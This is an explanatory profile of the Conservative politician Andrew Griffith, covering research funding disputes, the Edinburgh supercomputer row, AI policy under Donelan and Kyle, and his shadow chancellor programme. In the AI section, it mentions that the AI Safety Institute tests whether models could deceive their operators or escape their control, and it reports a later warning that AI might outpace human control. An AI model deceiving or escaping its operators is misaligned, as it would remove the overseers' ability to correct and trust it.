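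Most of the recorded criticism of Griffith's work as science minister came from MPs, and much of it concerned policies that other departments controlled. In January 2024 the Liberal Democrat MP Layla Moran described a constituent who was finishing a doctorate at Oxford with UKRI money. The government had raised the income needed to bring a foreign spouse to Britain, and the salary he had been offered was well below the new threshold, so his American wife, who was also finishing a doctorate at a British university, could not live with him. Moran asked why taxpayers should pay to train researchers whom immigration rules then forced out.

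Griffith replied that it was right for people from overseas to "do their fair share" for the economy, since they lived alongside the people who cleaned their labs and emptied their bins. He didn't address the waste of public money that Moran had described. He pointed out to other MPs that researchers from overseas carried out 41% of postgraduate research in Britain, and that the number of exceptional talent visas had risen by 76% in a year. Both figures suggest that Britain still attracted researchers, but they date from before the new income rule took effect.

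Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, raised the related problem of falling applications from foreign students, whose high fees universities use to cover research costs that grants don't meet. Griffith accused him of talking the country down. He said the government was spending more than ever, and that each public pound attracted £2 of private investment. He was describing research spending as a whole, and did not explain who would replace the universities' lost fees.

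In May Labour's Chris Elmore asked why the government was rushing to recruit a new head of UKRI when the current one would not leave until June 2025. The process normally took eight months, and he suspected that ministers wanted to choose before they lost an election. Griffith said he would "make no apologies for cracking on". Research Professional News' *RPN Live* reported that he had told an audience of research managers and journalists that he wanted candidates from the "widest range of backgrounds". Labour ministers eventually made the appointment.

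Donelan caused the worst dispute between DSIT and researchers. Shortly before Griffith arrived, she had posted on social media a letter to UKRI that accused Kate Sang, a professor on one of its advisory groups, of expressing support for Hamas. Sang brought a libel claim, and Donelan withdrew the accusation. The department paid £15,000 in damages and £19,385 in legal costs, according to The Independent. Donelan conceded that she could have written to UKRI in confidence, as Times Higher Education's *Donelan apologises for sharing UKRI letter online after payout* (2024) reported.

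Griffith was the minister for UKRI, so he had to respond too. He said that ministers "must not use intemperate language" but that it was time to "move on". When an MP asked how much official time and public money the affair had taken up, Griffith gave no figure in his written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Kate Sang*, 2024) and referred the MP to Donelan's statement to a Lords committee the day before.

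### Who handled AI

Griffith arrived eleven days after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AI was then the department's most prominent subject, and Donelan led on it. Viscount Camrose, a member of the House of Lords, was the minister for AI and intellectual property, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, often spoke on AI in the Commons. Griffith outranked both men but did not share their brief.

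In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan told MPs that the European Union and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration at the summit that AI should be safe, trustworthy and "human-centric". They had also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. Governments and leading companies had agreed that states should help to test the most advanced models before release, though all these commitments were voluntary.

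The government set up the AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share of the testing, carry out safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. It would test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it could deceive its operators or escape their control. The Institute was not a regulator, and would neither certify a model as safe nor decide whether a company could release it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In evidence to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Camrose put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade. It reported directly to Donelan, as he explained in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

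Sunak's government did not want a law on AI yet. In a policy paper of March 2023, it left oversight of AI to existing regulators, on the grounds that they understood how people used AI in their own industries. A new AI regulator would take years to build and would duplicate their work. The government also said in the paper that it expected to pass a law requiring regulators to have "due regard" to a set of principles such as safety and fairness. It then omitted that law from its programme for the parliamentary session that began in November.

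Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Commons science committee, pressed Donelan on this in December (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). She said that every country would eventually have to legislate, but that nobody yet fully understood the risks and a hasty law might stifle innovation. A bill also takes about a year to pass, and she expected the next models within six months. Clark asked how a one-clause bill that only required regulators to consider the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just one aspect of AI. Her point about timing was a good reason to start testing models without waiting for a law, but it did not explain why the government couldn't prepare a short bill at the same time.

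A second summit followed in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and Bhatti reported on it to the Commons the next day. Sixteen companies had promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within set limits. Labour's Sir Chris Bryant asked whether companies were still "marking their own homework". Bhatti accepted that the agreements were voluntary and said the government would legislate "when the time is right", according to Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

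### What Griffith said about AI

Griffith's own remarks on AI in Parliament were few and mostly short.

| Date | Occasion | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Question about AI skills for young people | The government was paying for scholarships, PhD places and fellowships in AI and other technologies |
| 22 November 2023 | Committee on copyright rules | AI training was a "very important issue" for the owners of creative work, and he would write to Matt Rodda, Labour's AI spokesman, about it |
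| 19 February 2024 | Debate on animal testing | AI was one of the tools that could help to replace animal experiments |
| 26 April 2024 | Written answer on AI research hubs | A research council had invested £86 million in the hubs |
| 22 May 2024 | Question about productivity in the health service | The government would spend £15.5 million on AI that finds cancer cells faster for radiotherapy |
| 22 May 2024 | Opening statement at DSIT questions | Britain was leading efforts to tackle the risks of AI |

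The April answer was his most detailed. An MP had asked about nine new research hubs, partnerships between universities and businesses. Griffith said they would work on problems ranging from healthcare treatments to lower-power electronics, and would create new companies. The £86 million was part of more than £300 million that the same council had put into AI research and training over twelve months. He did not mention safety in the answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

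Griffith spoke about the dangers of AI on 22 May because Donelan was in Seoul. The Secretary of State normally opens the part of question time in which MPs can raise any subject in the department's remit. In April Donelan had used this opening to discuss AI risks and a new agreement with the United States on testing, as Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024) records. Griffith's answers that day were about research and science education, and he praised a company that recycles circuit boards. In May he opened in her place and said she was building on the lead Britain had taken at Bletchley Park in tackling "the risks of artificial intelligence". He then moved on to quantum technology, life sciences and research spending, and finished by attacking Labour.

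A few minutes later Rodda said that AI developers had refused to share information with the Institute, "leaving it toothless", and called for binding regulation. Bhatti answered rather than Griffith, according to Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024). He rejected Rodda's description and said the government would legislate "at some point". The next day he told MPs that the Institute had carried out its first pre-release tests on models. That doesn't disprove Rodda's charge, because a voluntary system let some companies co-operate while others did not.

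In eight months as science minister, Griffith made one brief statement in the Commons about the risks of AI, on behalf of an absent colleague. He said much more about research funding, medical uses and economic growth. This shows little about how seriously he took the risks, since other ministers had the job of speaking about them. He did discuss safety in the fields he was responsible for. In his statement on engineering biology, he warned that the technology had both civilian and military uses and called for "sensible, proportionate precautions". In *Britain is ready to go forth and conquer space*, an article on space regulation, he listed safety and security among his priorities alongside innovation.

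## In opposition since July 2024: AI funding, business and the economy

Griffith became Shadow Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary on 8 July 2024, three days after he left the government, and held the post for four months. His main dispute with Peter Kyle, Labour's Secretary of State at DSIT, was over a supercomputer that the Conservatives had promised and Labour refused to fund.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

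In August 2024 Kyle shelved £1.3 billion of spending that the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier. According to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800 million of it was for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which funds computing power for AI. The university expected its computer to be 50 times faster than any other in Britain and had already spent £31 million on a building for it.

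DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. Griffith answered that officials had told ministers before the election that DSIT was likely to underspend that year, which is compatible with DSIT's account.

Griffith and Kyle argued about the computer in the Commons on 2 September, as recorded in the House of Commons' *Technology in Public Services* (2024). When a Conservative backbencher asked why he had cut the money for it, Kyle said he could not cut "something that did not exist in the first place". Griffith called the computer "fully costed". Kyle asked whether it was also fully funded, and Griffith said yes, because UKRI would pay for it. Donelan had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority, and the Conservative manifesto had promised the organisation a growing budget.

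Kyle focused on the manifesto, which the Conservatives had written after announcing the computer. He asked how Griffith, an accountant, could defend a commitment that relied on winning an election. Griffith then said that the project had never depended on a bigger budget and that the Treasury had "never loved" it. He urged Kyle to go back and fight for the money.

Griffith's claim about the underspend is hard to check. He had asked DSIT for the figures in July, but the reply instead gave a forecast overspend of £21.9 billion for the whole of government. Even if he was right, money left over in one year does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run.

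His argument about UKRI is better. Over five years, £800 million would have been less than 2% of its budget. But without extra money UKRI would have had to spend less on other research, and Griffith didn't say what it should cut. He also told Dawn Butler, a Labour MP who had asked about a different laboratory, that independent research councils allot such funding and ministers could not override them. That is hard to reconcile with his certainty that the same councils would have paid for the computer.

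Kyle repeated his case to a House of Lords committee in November. He said nobody had shown him "a single piece of paper" from DSIT that confirmed the funding, as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. Donelan's letter, as Griffith described it, shows that ministers wanted the computer, but not that they had set money aside for it. Kyle therefore had the stronger argument about the budget. But "did not exist" was an exaggeration, because the university had relied on the government's word and put up a building for the project.

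Labour reversed its decision in June 2025, announcing up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, almost as much as the funding it had shelved. The reversal supports Griffith's view that the machine was worth having, and Kyle's view that the money for it still had to be found.

### Questions about AI law

Griffith asks many written questions, which departments must answer in print. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Griffith* counts 508 since the 2024 election, 89 of them to DSIT. On 22 July 2024 he asked whether Kyle had talked to cabinet colleagues about a law on AI, to European ministers about the EU's AI Act, and to his American counterpart about tighter regulation.

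In an answer on legislation, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the junior minister Feryal Clark said the government would put "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems, and would consult the public first. In the replies about Europe and America, the government said Britain needed to engage with both. It did not say in any of the three replies whether Kyle had held the talks. When Griffith asked for an AI strategy a few days later, the department referred him to an action plan it was preparing on the economic opportunities of AI.

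In these questions, Griffith asked how far Labour had got with its plans without indicating whether he wanted a law himself. Kyle again promised "binding regulations" in the September debate, and Griffith, who spoke next, did not address the promise.

AI was no longer part of Griffith's brief when it returned to the top of the government's agenda. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, read a committee of MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham proposed four principles as a basis for international talks: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He credited Sunak with founding the Institute. The transcript was published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

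### Emily Middleton and the September speech

Griffith used much of his speech on 2 September to attack Kyle over a civil service appointment. DSIT had made Emily Middleton a director general, the second most senior rank in the service, to design its new digital centre. Griffith described her as a Labour supporter who had donated £66,000. He asked whether Kyle had told the department's top official and the Civil Service Commission about the donation, and why Kyle had not stood aside from the decision. He said the independent adviser on ministers' interests should investigate unless Kyle answered and published the correspondence.

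He had already asked at least five written questions about the post, and DSIT gave the same reply to all of them. It said the appointment was for a fixed term and had the necessary approvals, including the Commission's under an exception to its usual rules, and that the department would advertise permanent jobs openly. The reply explained how Middleton could get the job without open competition, but it did not mention a donation, which raised a possible conflict of interest.

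Other MPs were impatient with him. Max Wilkinson, a Liberal Democrat, said he had come for a debate about technology and wondered whether Griffith had any opinions on it. Labour's Gareth Snell recalled that a Conservative prime minister had called the civil service "the blob", and asked how that had affected civil servants' morale.

The rest of the speech was about getting more from public services through technology. Griffith wanted driverless trains, so that unions could not hold "passengers to ransom", farm robots to replace migrant labour, and better electronic tagging of offenders. He admitted that many new technologies affect workers, but said ministers should not let unions block them. He also asked Labour to match a Conservative promise to raise public research spending by another 10% over the parliament. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, asked whether his opposition to solar and wind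 farms made him the "shadow anti-science Secretary". He replied that solar panels belonged on roofs and car parks, not on productive farmland.

### Shadow Business Secretary

Badenoch became Conservative leader in November 2024 and on 5 November made Griffith Shadow Business and Trade Secretary, a job that suited his background better. He told the party conference in October 2025 that "it is business that pays the nation's bills", in a speech published as Griffith (2025), *Backing the makers*.

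His usual remedy was less regulation. When Donald Trump imposed tariffs in 2025, Griffith proposed in City AM that Britain respond by cutting red tape and attracting back "non-doms", wealthy residents who could once keep their foreign income out of British tax. In another article for the paper, he asked readers which City rules to abolish. He complained that reporting requirements had made companies' annual reports as thick as doorstops, and traced the problem to a Labour law of 2006.

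The main business law of the period was the Employment Rights Act, which Parliament passed in December 2025. Among other changes, it protects employees from unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. Labour argues that secure workers are better off and more productive. Griffith calls it the "(Un)Employment Rights Act", arguing that employers with more obligations will hire fewer people. As Shadow Chancellor he has promised to scrap its "job-killing measures", a phrase that leaves him room to keep the others. Barber notes that he has also criticised above-inflation increases in the minimum wage.

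Employers' groups shared his worry. While the bill was still before Parliament, the CBI (2025), which represents large companies, said the bill was damaging confidence and investment. But in the same sentence it complained about a rise in employers' National Insurance, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate. The CBI also represents those who bear the Act's costs rather than those it protects.

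### Replacing Mel Stride

On 31 August 2026 Badenoch sacked Stride and made Griffith shadow chancellor. According to a source in *Griffith replaces Stride in Tory reshuffle* (Alencar, 2026), she wanted to change the party's approach to growth, living standards and credibility. A Conservative source credited Stride with "seriousness and stability", praised Griffith's record in business, and said Griffith and Badenoch were in "complete lockstep" on tax and regulation. Claire Coutinho took over the business brief and became Griffith's deputy on the economy. Richard Fuller, who was Economic Secretary during the mini-budget, remained the party's spokesman on public spending.

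Supporters and opponents agreed on the direction of the change. Dean (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch's reshuffle has refreshed the Conservative Party*, welcomed a Shadow Chancellor who believed in private enterprise. Barber thought Badenoch was giving up Stride's caution for something closer to Truss's tax cuts. A year earlier the CBI had praised Stride for his "steadfast commitment to fiscal responsibility", so Griffith had to match Stride's reputation as well as overcome the association with Truss.

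### His programme

Griffith promised an "economic revolution" on the day of his appointment. He and Badenoch gave much of the detail at the party conference in Birmingham in early October.

| Proposal | What would change | The Conservative argument |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish stamp duty on main homes | Buyers would no longer pay tax when they purchase a home to live in | Moving would be cheaper and young people could buy sooner |
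| Scrap the "mansion tax" | Labour's levy on homes worth over £2 million would go | Lower taxes |
| Drop the Future Homes Standard | Builders would not have to fit low-carbon heating in new homes | New homes would cost less |
| End the packaging fee | Producers would stop paying for the disposal of their packaging | Businesses would save £1.5 billion and food would be cheaper |
| Abolish Natural England and the Environment Agency | The environment department would take over their work | Less bureaucracy and lower costs |
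| Leave the Aarhus Convention | The public would lose treaty rights over environmental decisions | Nuclear plants and other infrastructure could go ahead faster |
| Drill for more oil and gas | Producers would extract more in Britain | Lower energy costs |

He also promised to cut at least one tax at every Budget, to make tax simplification a mission for every Treasury minister, and to legislate to clear the way for projects such as a third runway at Heathrow.

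The most eye-catching claim was that these plans would take about £50,000 off the price of a new home. Conservative researchers based part of that figure on a 2023 document from Birmingham City Council, according to *Shadow chancellor to unveil plan for 'biggest deregulation bid in a generation'*, a Press Association report carried by Greatest Hits Radio. The document found that better insulation, heat pumps and a full set of solar panels could add £30,789 to the cost of a detached house. It also estimated that they would save the household £2,715 a year in energy, so they would pay for themselves in about eleven years. A buyer who moved within a few years might save money under Griffith's plan, but one who stayed for twenty would probably lose money.

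According to Alencar, the £50,000 also includes the saving from stamp duty. Pickard-Whitehead (2026) pointed out in *Kemi's Thatcher tribute act has a Truss-shaped problem* that many first-time buyers already pay no stamp duty on homes costing up to £300,000. They would not get that part of the £50,000. She argued that the main winners would be people buying expensive homes, especially in the south of England, where buyers pay 60% of the tax. She objected on similar grounds to the party's plan to exempt the family home from inheritance tax, at a cost of £6 billion. There is still a good case for abolishing stamp duty, because it penalises people for moving to a home that suits them better, but it is a weaker policy for helping the young, whom Griffith said he had in mind.

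The Bank of England had suggested that the packaging fee added half a percentage point to inflation, and the British Retail Consortium said it was "high time to review" the fee. The food industry's trade body asked for a simpler system, which is less than Griffith offered. If producers stop paying to deal with the waste, the bill is likely to return to councils and taxpayers.

His energy policy is the least certain to have the effects he claims. Companies sell North Sea oil and gas at prices that depend largely on international markets, so more drilling could bring jobs and tax revenue without making much difference to household bills.

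### The conference speech and the argument with Burnham

Griffith aimed much of his conference speech on 5 October 2026 at young people. He said Labour MPs talked about safe and legal routes for asylum seekers, and he asked what routes there were for "our own young people to get a job, buy a home". He begged those thinking of emigrating to "stay and help us win". Alencar (2026), in *Top Tory pleads with young people to stay in Britain*, cites an official estimate that 246,000 British nationals left in 2025, nearly half of them aged 16 to 34. The timing was awkward because Conservatives were quarrelling in public over their promise to keep the "triple lock", which working people pay for and which raises the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%.

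The policies were better received than the speech. The Times praised his measures in an editorial, but its sketch writer, Tom Peck, wrote that he seemed to have finished "without anyone noticing". John Crace of the Guardian called the speech the worst ever. Both verdicts appear in *The Times on the Shadow Chancellor's speech to the Tory Conference*, a post by the socialist blogger kmflett (2026). Lawrence Newport, who runs the campaign group Looking for Growth, called the commitments "significant and radical" but said the country needed more.

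Griffith had spent September pressing the government over the Budget that John Healey, Burnham's Chancellor, was to present on 28 October. He called on Labour to rule out further tax rises on business (Koopman, 2026, *Andrew Griffith tells Burnham to rule out Budget tax rises*). The next morning he told the BBC that the world was going through a difficult time and that the government should not make it worse by raising taxes (Allingham and Lynch, 2026, *Do not make a difficult time worse with tax hikes*).

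The two parties disagree about control of essential services as well as tax rates. Burnham argued that Britain had lost economic control by selling essential services to private owners, and promised a ten-year plan to recover "more control of the basics". In City AM on 30 September, Griffith called this a plan for socialism, and in his prepared conference remarks he called it a "fever dream of the 1970s".

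Griffith wrote about tax again in City AM on 20 October. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours low and simple taxes, had ranked Britain 30th of 38 rich countries for the competitiveness of its tax system, down from 21st in 2014. Griffith attributed the fall to other countries simplifying their taxes while Britain had not. He noted that Estonia came first despite a poor score for taxes on consumption, because the rest of its system was so good. Britain, he said, did well only on its rules for cross-border income. He admitted that politicians had promised lower taxes for years while the burden rose to record levels. The Conservatives governed for ten of the twelve years his comparison covers, and he was a Treasury minister for one of them.

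### The mini-budget returns

Labour first responded to his appointment by raising his record in 2022. Emma Reynolds, the minister in charge of public spending, said that he had backed Truss for leader and served in the Treasury during the mini-budget. David Pinto-Duschinsky, a Labour MP, asked whether he had apologised to the millions he had made poorer. It did not help him that Truss congratulated him and declared that the "economic establishment" must be "taken on".

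Burnham joined in, and Annabel Denham of the Telegraph dismissed his remarks as "tediously predictable jibes" about a four-year-old statement. kmflett (2026) quotes her in *Does it matter that the latest Tory Shadow Chancellor helped write ...* and replies that Burnham had a point, since Truss was still a party member. Reynolds was more careful than most of the critics and did not say that Griffith wrote the mini-budget, so his denial does not answer her.

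Griffith and the Conservatives now propose more than £47 billion of spending cuts. *Tory Shadow Chancellor who helped write Liz Truss's 2022 Mini-Budget* (kmflett, 2026) quotes the Guardian's figures for some of them: £8 billion from cutting 132,000 civil service jobs, over £7 billion from international aid and £1.6 billion from Labour's clean energy scheme. The blog presents the cuts as a continuation of the destruction caused by the mini-budget. Many people would lose jobs or services under cuts on that scale, but the mini-budget frightened investors because its tax cuts were unfunded.

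Griffith inherited most of this plan from Stride, who had announced £47 billion of savings in October 2025. The civil service cut would save about £60,000 a job, which is plausible once pensions and other costs are included, though redundancy payments would reduce the savings at first. Savings like these take years to arrive, so if Griffith cut taxes first, he would have to borrow in the meantime.
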